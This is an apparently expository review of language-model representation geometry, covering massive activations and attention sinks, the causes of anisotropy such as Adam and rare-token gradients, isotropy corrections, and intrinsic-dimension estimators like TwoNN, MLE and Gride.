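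This near-constant vector helps to produce attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Each attention block contains several attention heads, which compute their own attention weights. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the current and all earlier positions. Keys are linear functions of the normalised hidden states, so a spike token has almost the same key in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key, so that it attends to the spike token when other tokens provide little useful information.

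### Two other accounts of the spike

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) find that massive activations start in one layer of each model. They attribute them to both that layer's feed-forward block and the RMSNorm before it, which also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. When they removed that RMSNorm from Qwen3-4B, the massive activations were much smaller but still present. When they removed the feed-forward block, large values appeared in the middle layers but faded.

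This is compatible with the quadratic amplifier, since Sun and colleagues fold the RMSNorm weights into the matrices that follow. The two groups also partly agree on the locations. Shi and colleagues put the onset in Qwen3-8B at layer 7, which matches Sun and colleagues' block 14. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues name only layer 4, while Sun and colleagues found that blocks 8 and 10, in layers 4 and 5, both contribute. Attributing the onset to a single layer is therefore a slight oversimplification for some models.

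Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that SiLU barely changes its input. For first tokens in six models, they measured the cosine between SiLU's input and output and the ratio of their lengths, both of which should be near 1 if the assumption holds. The cosine and ratio were 0.97 and 0.81 for Llama 2 7B, the only model they count as approximately satisfying the assumption, and 0.23 and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

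Mao and colleagues propose instead that one input coordinate controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B, it is coordinate 894 of the vector entering the second layer's feed-forward block. In one example, its value was 8.8 for the first token, while all the token's other coordinates were below 2 in magnitude. They then fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1,742 did not.

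Mao and colleagues' explanation, like the earlier one, involves squaring. If one input coordinate x grows large, SiLU passes some projections and blocks others, depending on the sign of their weights, and the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, most of that vector's length is in the few coordinates that spike. The two explanations would be the same if s lay along a single coordinate axis, but Mao and colleagues' version covers more models because it doesn't require SiLU to leave its input unchanged.

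Their own intervention, though, suggests that one coordinate doesn't fully explain the sink. They overwrote coordinate 894 for the first token in ten sentences and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer. Values of −7.5 or lower reduced the share from 0.89 to about 0.46. The share stayed near 0.89 for every value from −2.5 upwards, including 0, so the sink doesn't require a large positive value. Ordinary tokens also have values around 0 in this coordinate but don't become sinks, so the first token's other coordinates must matter too.

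The papers also disagree about where spikes start in the Llama 3.1 family. Shi and colleagues report layer 6 for the 8B model and layer 7 for its instruction-tuned version. Mao and colleagues find the spike in the second layer of a DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Different definitions of emergence may explain the difference, since Shi and colleagues look for a sudden jump in size while Mao and colleagues use a threshold of 100. Researchers should therefore check a published layer number against the model they are using.

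### Training models without spikes

Language models can work without massive activations if their design discourages them from the start. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual next tokens. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads in which one position in the first half of the text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

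| Design | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Normalise each block's output as well | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Same, but normalise only queries and keys at the input | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| Replace RMSNorm with a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Add a gate to attention that depends on the hidden state | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

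All four changes cut the largest activation by at least 86% without raising perplexity. Three of them left the sinks largely intact, so a model doesn't need spikes to form sinks. A model can also form spikes with few sinks. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell to 13% and the largest activation rose to 38,470, while perplexity stayed at 10.1.

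Models whose feed-forward blocks were replaced with a single linear layer or with more attention still reached peaks of 688 and 637, respectively. The quadratic amplifier is therefore an efficient way to produce large values, but models can also build them up more slowly. The experiments measured quality only by perplexity, so they don't rule out worse performance on particular tasks.

Removing the spikes from a finished model can sharply reduce its accuracy. Shi and colleagues zeroed the largest coordinates of the first token's vector in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell from 80% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. On ARC-C, a set of mostly four-choice science questions, it fell from 87% to 29%. Zeroing random coordinates also lowered accuracy, to 56% on PIQA and 58% on ARC-C, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of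 the spikes. Zeroing the coordinates with the largest RMSNorm weights left accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

These losses are consistent with the small effects that Timkey and van Schijndel saw. Timkey and van Schijndel removed single coordinates late in older models, whereas Shi and colleagues removed many at once from a model that had come to depend on them during training. Researchers can safely correct for outliers in a copy of the hidden states used for analysis, but editing the states while the model runs can break the model.

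### Correcting for outliers in practice

The correction that worked best for Timkey and van Schijndel was standardisation. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by that coordinate's standard deviation:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Unlike whitening, it leaves correlations between coordinates in place, so it needs only two numbers per coordinate and no full covariance matrix.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections against human ratings of how similar or related two words are, using 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Standardisation brought cosine similarities closer to the ratings in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean helped in most models but failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because it doesn't reduce the outlier dimensions' very high variance. Replacing each vector's coordinates with their ranks improved the match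 with the ratings in every layer, though often by less than standardisation did.

After correction, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, or better. In these models, at least, a few coordinates had masked information about word meaning that earlier researchers had concluded was lost in the last layers.

It is worth comparing the lengths of hidden states at different positions before standardising them. If first-position vectors are far longer than the rest, they should be analysed separately, along with the vectors for any full stops or line breaks that are also unusually long. If a model puts a special start marker before every text, the marker occupies the first position, so the vector for the first real word may have a normal length.

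The order matters because spikes distort the standard deviations. Suppose a coordinate equals 1,000 for the first of every 128 tokens and otherwise varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Its standard deviation over all the tokens is about 88. Dividing by 88 shrinks the ordinary variation to about 0.01, which almost removes the coordinate's influence for the other 127 tokens. Calculating the mean and standard deviation without the first tokens avoids this.

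Researchers should report results both with and without the outliers. If two texts look alike only when one outlier coordinate is included, the similarity may reflect position or punctuation rather than meaning. If a probe works only with that coordinate, the coordinate may carry real information, and researchers should then check whether it still helps on texts matched for length and punctuation.

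## What causes anisotropy, and whether removing it helps

Researchers have attributed anisotropy to the way models learn about rare tokens, to the optimiser, to the attention mechanism and to the structure of language. The rare-token and optimiser explanations concern the embedding tables, while the attention and language explanations also cover hidden states. The cause matters because removing anisotropy would do little harm if it is only a side effect of training, but would make the model worse if it is useful structure.

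### Rare tokens and the softmax gradient

*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) reported that almost every pair of word embeddings in a translation model had a positive cosine. By contrast, Word2Vec's vectors and the output vectors of an image classifier were spread around the origin. The translation model used one table for both input and output, so any change training made to its unembeddings also changed its input embeddings.

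Training lowers the loss, −ln p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gives to the token t that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss with respect to token i's unembedding e_i is

∂L/∂e_i = (p_i − δ_it) h

Here h is the normalised final hidden state, and δ_it is 1 if i is the correct token and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards h and every other token's vector moves away from h.

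If token i never occurs as the next token in a batch of B positions, δ_it is 0 throughout and the average gradient is

g_i = (1/B) Σ_b p_i^(b) h_b

Suppose the batch contains two final hidden states, (3, 1) and (3, −1). A token with a probability of 0.01 at both positions has the gradient (0.03, 0). Another, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, has the gradient (0.045, 0.005). Both token embeddings move almost straight left, because the mean of the hidden states points right. Most of the vocabulary is absent from any one batch, so most token embeddings receive this shared push at most training steps.

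Gao and colleagues proved that the optimal embedding for a token absent from the training data is infinitely far from the origin if some direction has a negative dot product with every final hidden state. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

Layer normalisation, which their model used, makes this likely. It shifts and rescales each vector so that its coordinates sum to zero and have variance 1, then multiplies coordinate i by a learned gain γ_i and adds a learned bias b_i. Every output y therefore satisfies

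Σ y_i/γ_i = Σ b_i/γ_i

If the right-hand side is not zero, all the outputs lie in a plane that misses the origin, and one of the two directions perpendicular to that plane has a negative dot product with all of them. This is not guaranteed in Llama, because its RMSNorm neither centres the coordinates nor adds a bias. Rare tokens can still drift together in Llama if the final hidden states have a nonzero mean.

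When a token occurs, training pulls it towards its own contexts. Gao and colleagues showed that, under some smoothness conditions, the ideal position of a sufficiently rare token stays close to that of a token that never occurs. Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their ideal positions are close to each other.

As a remedy, they added the average cosine between word embeddings to the training loss as a penalty. Perplexity on WikiText-2 fell by 2.0 points, and translation between English and German improved by about 1 point of BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. However, Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that embeddings can still degenerate under this penalty in certain conditions.

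### The optimiser

The softmax gradient pushes most tokens away from h, but it cannot by itself move the average of the unembeddings. In the three-token example from the first section, the model gave "on", "quietly" and "the" probabilities of 73%, 24% and 3%. If the next token is "on", gradient descent with learning rate η moves its unembedding by 0.27ηh and the other two by −0.24ηh and −0.03ηh. These updates sum to zero, so their average stays the same. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* shows that this holds at every step of plain gradient descent, with or without momentum.

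Developers usually train language models with Adam instead. Adam divides each coordinate's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. On the first step, this makes every coordinate's update the same size, however small its gradient. In the example, "on" moves by (η, η) and the other two tokens each move by (−η, −η), so the mean moves by (−η/3, −η/3).

The imbalance persists because the running average is roughly proportional to a token's frequency. If one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam scales its gradients up 100 times as much. Coupled Adam replaces each token's running average with the mean across the vocabulary, so the updates cancel again.

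The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in this respect. The table shows results for the larger models, and each entry comes from one run. The relative mean is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding.

| Parameters and training tokens | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam | Relative mean, Adam | Relative mean, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
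| 1.3 billion, 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 billion, 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

One change to the optimiser cut the relative mean by 66% to 93%, which is good evidence that Adam causes most of the shared mean in these tables. The researchers suspect that weight tying causes the rest but did not test this. Removing the mean barely affected the loss. The loss was slightly higher with the smaller datasets, which were close to the most efficient size for these models, and only 0.001 to 0.002 lower with four times as much data. Some smaller models improved more. For example, the loss of a 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens fell from 3.03 to 2.97, averaged over three runs.

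### Attention

Neither explanation directly accounts for the high cosine similarities that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2's middle layers, because those are between hidden states. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that anisotropy is inherent to the transformer architecture and not merely a result of how tokens are distributed in the training data. Other theoretical work attributes a loss of rank in intermediate hidden states to self-attention.

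One way attention could have this effect is by averaging. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different positions, which preserves their shared mean but partly cancels their differences. Suppose the vectors have a mean of length 1 and a total variance of 9, which gives an average cosine of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If a head averages nine independent vectors equally, the variance falls to 1 and the average cosine between outputs rises to 0.5. The residual stream weakens the effect of averaging because the model adds the head's output to the original vector instead of replacing that vector.

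Machina and Mercer challenged the architectural explanation in *Anisotropy is not inherent to transformers* (2024). According to *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, they found that large Pythia models were more isotropic than comparable models and attributed this to Pythia's separate input and output embedding tables. Kulkarni and colleagues also found low cosine similarities between the final hidden states of small transformers they trained. But Pythia isn't isotropic throughout. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* found that, before the final layer, its average cosine similarity was far higher than that of a Llama or a Mistral model.

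Self-attention may contribute to anisotropy, but all these models use it, so it can't on its own determine how anisotropic a model becomes or make the anisotropy severe. It also isn't necessary, since models without it, such as ELMo and Mamba, can be anisotropic too.

### The structure of language

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that language itself favours a few directions and that training amplifies them. They assume that vectors with related meanings lie near a smooth, curved surface with few dimensions. Over a short distance, such a surface curves away from its tangent plane (the flat plane that touches it at the starting point) by much less than the distance moved.

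On the curve y = x²/2, for example, a step of 0.1 from the origin along x raises y by only 0.005. The gradient for a linear layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so if the error signals are equal, the weights that multiply x get updates 20 times as large as those that multiply y. Later layers then rely more on x, which strengthens the next updates in the same direction. Bernas and colleagues derive this imbalance by comparing upper limits on the two gradients, so the imbalance is plausible but not guaranteed.

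The imbalance should be greatest for frequent tokens if their vectors stay closest to a central position. To check this, the researchers tracked how far each input embedding moved around its average position during training. In Pythia and SmolLM2, more frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, a family of models that read text in both directions, with correlations of −0.2 and 0.1.

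They then tested whether gradients are stronger along the directions in which hidden states already vary most. For ten models, they found these directions using hidden states from the first 30% of training. They call the space these directions span a concept subspace, although the directions need not match concepts that a person would recognise. They compared the gradient's strength per dimension in this subspace with that in an orthogonal subspace of the same size.

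Early in training, gradients were often at least ten times stronger in the concept subspace. In the middle layer of the 610-million-parameter EuroBERT, the ratio was 21 early in training and 2.3 near the end. Removing the concept subspace raised an isotropy score of that layer's gradients by 24% early on but by only 1.8% later. Removing the control subspace changed the score by about 0.2% or less. Bernas and colleagues conclude that early training creates most of the anisotropy and that later updates are too small to undo it.

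The control makes this result less convincing than the ratios suggest. The concept subspace contains the hidden states' highest-variance directions, so the control has lower variance by construction. The gradients in the test are products of error signals and centred hidden states, so they are larger in high-variance directions even if the error signals are unrelated to the hidden states. If the variance were 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, unrelated error signals would give a ratio of 100. Shuffling the error signals between tokens would show how much of the measured ratio comes from variance alone. The models also processed only ordinary text, so the test can't separate the effects of the structure of language from the effects of how neural networks learn in general.

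### Training choices, effective rank and performance

If anisotropy harmed language models, a measure of it should predict how well they perform. Earlier studies of Pythia had linked a low effective rank in the unembeddings to poor performance, but they hadn't varied the training conditions systematically. Kulkarni and colleagues did so with their 108 small models, varying the number of training tokens from 8 to 128 billion, as well as the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training.

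Models with a higher effective rank usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. The training choices help to explain why:

- **Batch size:** Larger batches gave a higher effective rank, but the loss was lowest at intermediate sizes.
- **Weight decay:** Stronger weight decay also raised the rank, yet the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay.
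- **Final learning rate:** Stopping at 10% of the peak learning rate preserved more rank than reducing it to 1% or zero, but it gave a higher loss.
- **Training data:** More tokens improved both rank and loss, so the two could appear linked even if neither affected the other.

Effective rank also did not predict how well the models adapted to Python code or how much they forgot while adapting. A model's loss on its original kind of text predicted its performance on unfamiliar text better than effective rank did. Effective rank was more useful for predicting the effects of quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation reduced performance most in models with a very low effective rank, although the relationship was inconsistent in the largest models.

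Some small Pythia models get worse near the end of training, just as their effective rank drops. This timing had suggested that low rank caused the decline. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with the same configuration as the smallest Pythia, except that its attention and feed-forward blocks ran one after the other rather than in parallel. Neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. Another version, trained on less data in smaller batches, had a much lower rank but still didn't get worse. Low rank alone therefore doesn't explain the decline, at least in models of this size.

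### Attempts to make models more isotropic

The idea that isotropy helps came largely from work on fixed word vectors such as Word2Vec's. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath subtracted the mean from such vectors and removed the few principal directions with the most variance. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues credit this kind of correction with better results on downstream tasks in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021). The correction can change the spectrum drastically. In the near-line example, with one coordinate of variance 10,000 and 99 of variance 1, removing the top direction raises the participation ratio from 1.02 to 99.

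Removing the top principal direction can also delete useful information. If harmful and harmless texts form two round clusters centred at +30 and −30 along one axis, that axis is the top principal direction. Removing it leaves the embeddings spread evenly in all the remaining directions, but the two groups can no longer be told apart.

To test whether isotropy also helps transformers, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with one of three corrections. The first was Gao and colleagues' cosine penalty. The second, spectrum control, pushed the singular values of the output weights towards a more even distribution. The third was a flow model, a reversible network that maps hidden states to a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

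On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, corrected versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT scored significantly higher than the originals in only 2 of 100 comparisons. Chance alone could easily produce that many at the 5% significance threshold the researchers used. In translation, spectrum control raised an isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00 but lowered BLEU from 26.2 to 22.9 for English and Romanian, and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German and English. Spectrum control also made summaries slightly worse.

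These results are a good reason not to force isotropy on a finished transformer, but they don't show that isotropy itself is harmful. Spectrum control changed weights that the rest of the model already depended on, and that change could have caused the damage. The cosine penalty didn't change the isotropy scores in translation and summarisation, so its lack of effect there is little evidence about whether isotropy helps or hurts.

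Rudman and Eickhoff (2024) developed a penalty that can raise or lower isotropy during training. It uses IsoScore*, a version of IsoScore with a more stable estimate of the covariance matrix. Bernas and colleagues report that preserving or increasing anisotropy improved performance on downstream tasks in many settings. This could help a classifier because training it to separate two groups adds variance along the direction between them, which a penalty for uneven variance would counteract.

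Training with a more isotropic embedding table from the start doesn't reliably help either. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* compares Coupled Adam with plain gradient descent for the embeddings of a 125-million-parameter model. With 5 billion training tokens, gradient descent gave a higher isotropy score (0.99 vs. 0.94) but a worse loss (3.17 vs. 3.12). The two methods also differ in how well they optimise, so isotropy may not explain the gap in loss.

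Another experiment varied the size of Coupled Adam's updates to the embeddings. The isotropy score fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. However, the score depends on the length of the vectors. The relative mean rose only from 0.01 to 0.06, so most of the fall in the score came from longer embeddings rather than a stronger shared direction. The stable loss is therefore not strong evidence that isotropy is irrelevant.

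### Defect, by-product or useful compression

The strongest case for calling anisotropy a defect comes from comparing raw vectors. In the 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, Coupled Adam raised the correlation between the embeddings' cosine similarities and human ratings of word similarity from 0.54 to 0.67, but it barely changed the model's predictions. Someone who needs better similarity scores can centre a copy of the vectors without changing the model.

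The shared mean in embedding tables is better described as a by-product, because Adam produces most of it and models trained without this mean perform about equally well. The evidence comes from models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and it doesn't establish where the shared mean in hidden states comes from.

Unequal variance is harder to dismiss as a by-product. The ICML 2026 summary of *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* attributes the narrow shape to training, which compresses language into a few useful directions. Rudman and Eickhoff changed the geometry and measured the effect on performance, so their results support this view better than the gradient test does. But some high-variance directions, such as the outlier dimensions, mostly encode position or punctuation. Subtracting the mean is therefore a reasonable default for comparing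 vectors, but researchers should check what a high-variance direction encodes before removing it.

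## Intrinsic dimension: how it is estimated and what the estimates mean

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how the data vary near a given point, whereas average cosine and the covariance spectrum describe the whole cloud of vectors. Researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring hidden states, and the estimates are often only a few tens even when the hidden states have thousands of coordinates. The estimates rise and fall through a model's layers in a regular pattern, but researchers disagree about what the pattern means.

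### Counting dimensions on a curve

The points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, spread in three directions, so their covariance spectrum has three nonzero variances. But the helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate any point on it.

To make this precise, count how many points lie within a small distance r of a given point. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve, multiplies it by 4 on a surface and multiplies it by 8 in a solid. In d dimensions, the count grows as r^d. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* uses the limiting form of this rule, called the pointwise dimension:

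d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around the point x, and μ(B(x, r)) is the share of the data inside it.

Intrinsic dimension can be lower or higher than the participation ratio. A helix with equal variance in all three directions has a participation ratio of 3 and an intrinsic dimension of 1. The near-line from earlier has a participation ratio of 1.02, but its intrinsic dimension is 100, because all 100 coordinates vary independently around every point.

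A finite sample can't show what happens as r shrinks to 0, so every estimate depends on scale. For example, a helix of radius 1 and height 1 with 1,000 turns has neighbouring turns 0.001 apart. Ten thousand random points on it lie about 0.6 apart along the curve, so most of a point's nearest neighbours are on other turns, and the sample looks like the two-dimensional surface of a cylinder. With 60 million points, the spacing along the curve drops to about 0.0001, so the nearest neighbours are mostly on the same turn and the sample looks one-dimensional.

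### The TwoNN estimator

TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates intrinsic dimension using only each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that points are spread evenly at random over the small region that contains both neighbours.

Under that assumption, once T₂ is known, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius T₂. The fraction of the ball's volume that lies within distance T₁ is

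U = (T₁/T₂)^d

so U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Taking logarithms gives

ln(T₂/T₁) = −ln(U) / d

The average of −ln(U) is 1, so the average of ln(T₂/T₁) is 1/d. To estimate d, a researcher averages the log ratio over all the points and inverts the result. An average of 0.05 gives 1/0.05, or 20 dimensions.

An average log ratio of 0.05 means the second neighbour is typically 5% farther away than the first. On a curve, it is typically 2.7 times as far away, and in 100 dimensions only 1% farther. High estimates therefore come from nearly equal distances, so small errors in those distances can change the estimate a lot. For example, if the average log ratio falls from 0.011 to 0.010, the estimate rises from 91 to 100.

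Multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change their ratios, so the estimate doesn't depend on the overall size of the cloud. With 10,000 independent points, the random error is about 1% of the estimate.

### Maximum likelihood and Gride

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), published in 2004, uses k neighbours instead of two. Its estimate at the point x is

d(x) = 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln(T_k/T_i) ]

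where the sum runs over the k − 1 closer neighbours. For example, suppose a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00. The log ratios are 0.105, 0.051 and 0.020, their average is 0.059, and the estimate is about 17. With k = 2 and the log ratios averaged over all points before inverting, MLE becomes TwoNN.

MLE gives a separate estimate for each point, and the overall result depends on how these are averaged. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists two options, the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean, which is the inverse of the average of the inverses. For estimates of 10 and 40, the ordinary mean is 25 and the harmonic mean is 16. The ordinary mean overestimates the dimension even when every assumption holds, by 12.5% with k = 10 nearest neighbors.

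Gride, which Denti and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the distances to more distant neighbours, usually the k-th and the 2k-th. Because the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance by about 2^(1/d). In 20 dimensions, that is an increase of 3.5%. If the points are evenly spread, the ratio μ = T_2k/T_k has the probability density

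f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [ B(k, k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1) ]

Here B(k, k) is the beta function, a constant that depends only on k. Gride's estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. With k = 1, the density becomes d/μ^(d+1), which is the distribution TwoNN assumes.

Using more distant neighbours makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, which distorts short distances most, but more sensitive to curvature and differences in density. Researchers therefore try several values of k, the number of neighbours, and look for a range over which the estimate barely changes.

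### The peak in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied Gride to five models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo and OPT. Each model has 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split them into groups of 10,000, and used the hidden state of the last token in each sequence.

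In all five models, the estimates rose to a peak and then fell. They became high around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20, except in OPT, where they were high from about layer 17 to layer 23. Each model also had a second peak near the last layer, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters had the same profile, and the peak was higher in the larger model.

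Two comparisons suggest that the peak reflects something the models learned. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each text collection before cutting it into sequences, the estimates stayed low in all layers. They also report that untrained models have no peak, and that as Pythia trained, the estimates grew and the peak became more pronounced.

The researchers used different scales (k) for different conditions, which slightly weakens these comparisons. For Llama 3, they used k = 32 on normal text from a collection of novels and k = 128 on the shuffled version. For Pythia on two of the collections, they used k = 4 at training step 512 and k = 32 at step 4,000. Doubling or halving k barely changed their main profiles, but k differs here by a factor of four for Llama 3 and eight for Pythia.

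The peak also coincided with a change in which properties classifiers could predict well from the hidden states. Cheng and colleagues trained a small neural network on each layer to predict properties of a sentence. Accuracy at predicting sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Accuracy on more abstract tasks, such as detecting two swapped words or a noun replaced by a random one, reached or approached its maximum within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for toxic comments and for positive or negative film reviews also levelled off there.

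Accuracy on the abstract tasks then stayed roughly constant while the estimated dimension fell. So this information can remain available without high-dimensional hidden states, even if it first becomes available where the dimension is high.

Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65 (p = 0.01). The correlation between the peak's height and the error was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each model appears three times among the 15 points, so the points aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-values imply.

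Joshi and colleagues found a similar hump in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. It was clearest in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks and more gradual in the hidden states, as one would expect from a running sum of those outputs. For most models, the peak came close to the layer where one answer began to score higher than the others when intermediate vectors were multiplied by the unembeddings.

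Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension in six smaller models using passages from Wikipedia. Mabrok pooled the hidden states from every token position, rather than only the last, which gave about 1,800 vectors per layer.

| Model | Coordinates | TwoNN peak | MLE peak | MLE, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
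| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks all lie between 19 and 22, although the number of coordinates ranges from 768 to 2,048. The small sample alone doesn't explain such low values, because 1,800 points from a perfectly round cloud in 768 dimensions would still give a TwoNN estimate above 100. A flat cloud with most of its variance in a few tens of directions could produce similar estimates, so the values don't establish that the vectors lie on a curved 20-dimensional surface. The MLE peaks are 20% to 39% higher than the TwoNN peaks for the same vectors, so a difference of a few dimensions between two papers may come from the choice of estimator.

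### Testing the estimators on known shapes

When the true dimension is high, these estimators give values that are far too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* tested TwoNN and MLE on 5,000 random points in balls of known dimension, with 20 samples per dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Changing the number of neighbours didn't remove the error. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more coordinates made little difference to the estimates.

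The estimates are too low because even the nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. If 5,000 points are spread uniformly through a 100-dimensional unit ball, a smaller ball of radius r around the centre contains one point on average when r^100 is 1/5,000, which makes r about 0.92. The centre's nearest neighbour is therefore almost as far away as the edge. Most points are also close to the edge, since half the volume lies in the outer 0.7% of the radius. As a ball around such a point grows, a larger share of it falls outside the data, so the number of neighbours rises more slowly than r^100. A rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 55 for this sample.

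Estimates can also be too high. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) describes a test on up to 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, which has dimension 1. MLE failed to recover that dimension, and TwoNN's estimate diverged to infinity.

The even spacing causes this. Away from the ends, each point has one neighbour on either side at the same distance, so T₂/T₁ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. TwoNN divides by the average of these logarithms, which is close to 0. MLE is less affected because it uses more neighbours. On a long, evenly spaced line, with k = 20, its estimate is about 1.2.

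Noise can have the same effect on randomly spaced points. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours on a curve are 0.001 and 0.002 away, and noise then moves every point by 0.1 in a random direction in a space with 4,096 coordinates. Both neighbours are now about 0.14 away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and the TwoNN estimate is high, even though the original points lay on a curve. A small sample makes this harder to correct, because correcting it with Gride requires neighbours that are farther apart than the distance noise moves them but still close enough that the curve between them is nearly straight.

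Mordacq and colleagues used a different estimator, based on the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. In d dimensions, the network's total length grows as n^((d−1)/d), where n is the number of points. On a curve, d is 1 and the exponent is 0, so adding points hardly lengthens the network. The estimator correctly gave the helix a dimension of 1. Most of their experiments concern image models, however, so they don't show that it is accurate for language models.

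### Why the true dimension cannot rise

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, by Schulte and Rügamer, argues that the problem goes beyond calibration, because the rising part of the layer profile can't be a rise in intrinsic dimension, even one measured with a constant bias.

The argument concerns Lipschitz maps. A map f is Lipschitz if some fixed number L limits how much it can stretch distances:

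|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

Suppose a ball of radius r around x contains a certain share of the data. A Lipschitz map f with constant L sends all of those points to within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least that share. In the definition of pointwise dimension, replacing r with Lr only adds the constant log L to log r, and this constant becomes negligible as r approaches 0 because log r tends to minus infinity. The dimension at f(x) is therefore at most the dimension at x. For example, a Lipschitz map can't turn a curve into a surface, though it can stretch, bend or flatten the curve.

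Linear maps, normalisation, residual additions and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz. Standard self-attention is Lipschitz only if its inputs stay within a bounded region. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. For transformers, this result holds when the inputs stay within such a region. The same reasoning covers data that lie on several separate surfaces, because the dimension is defined at each point.

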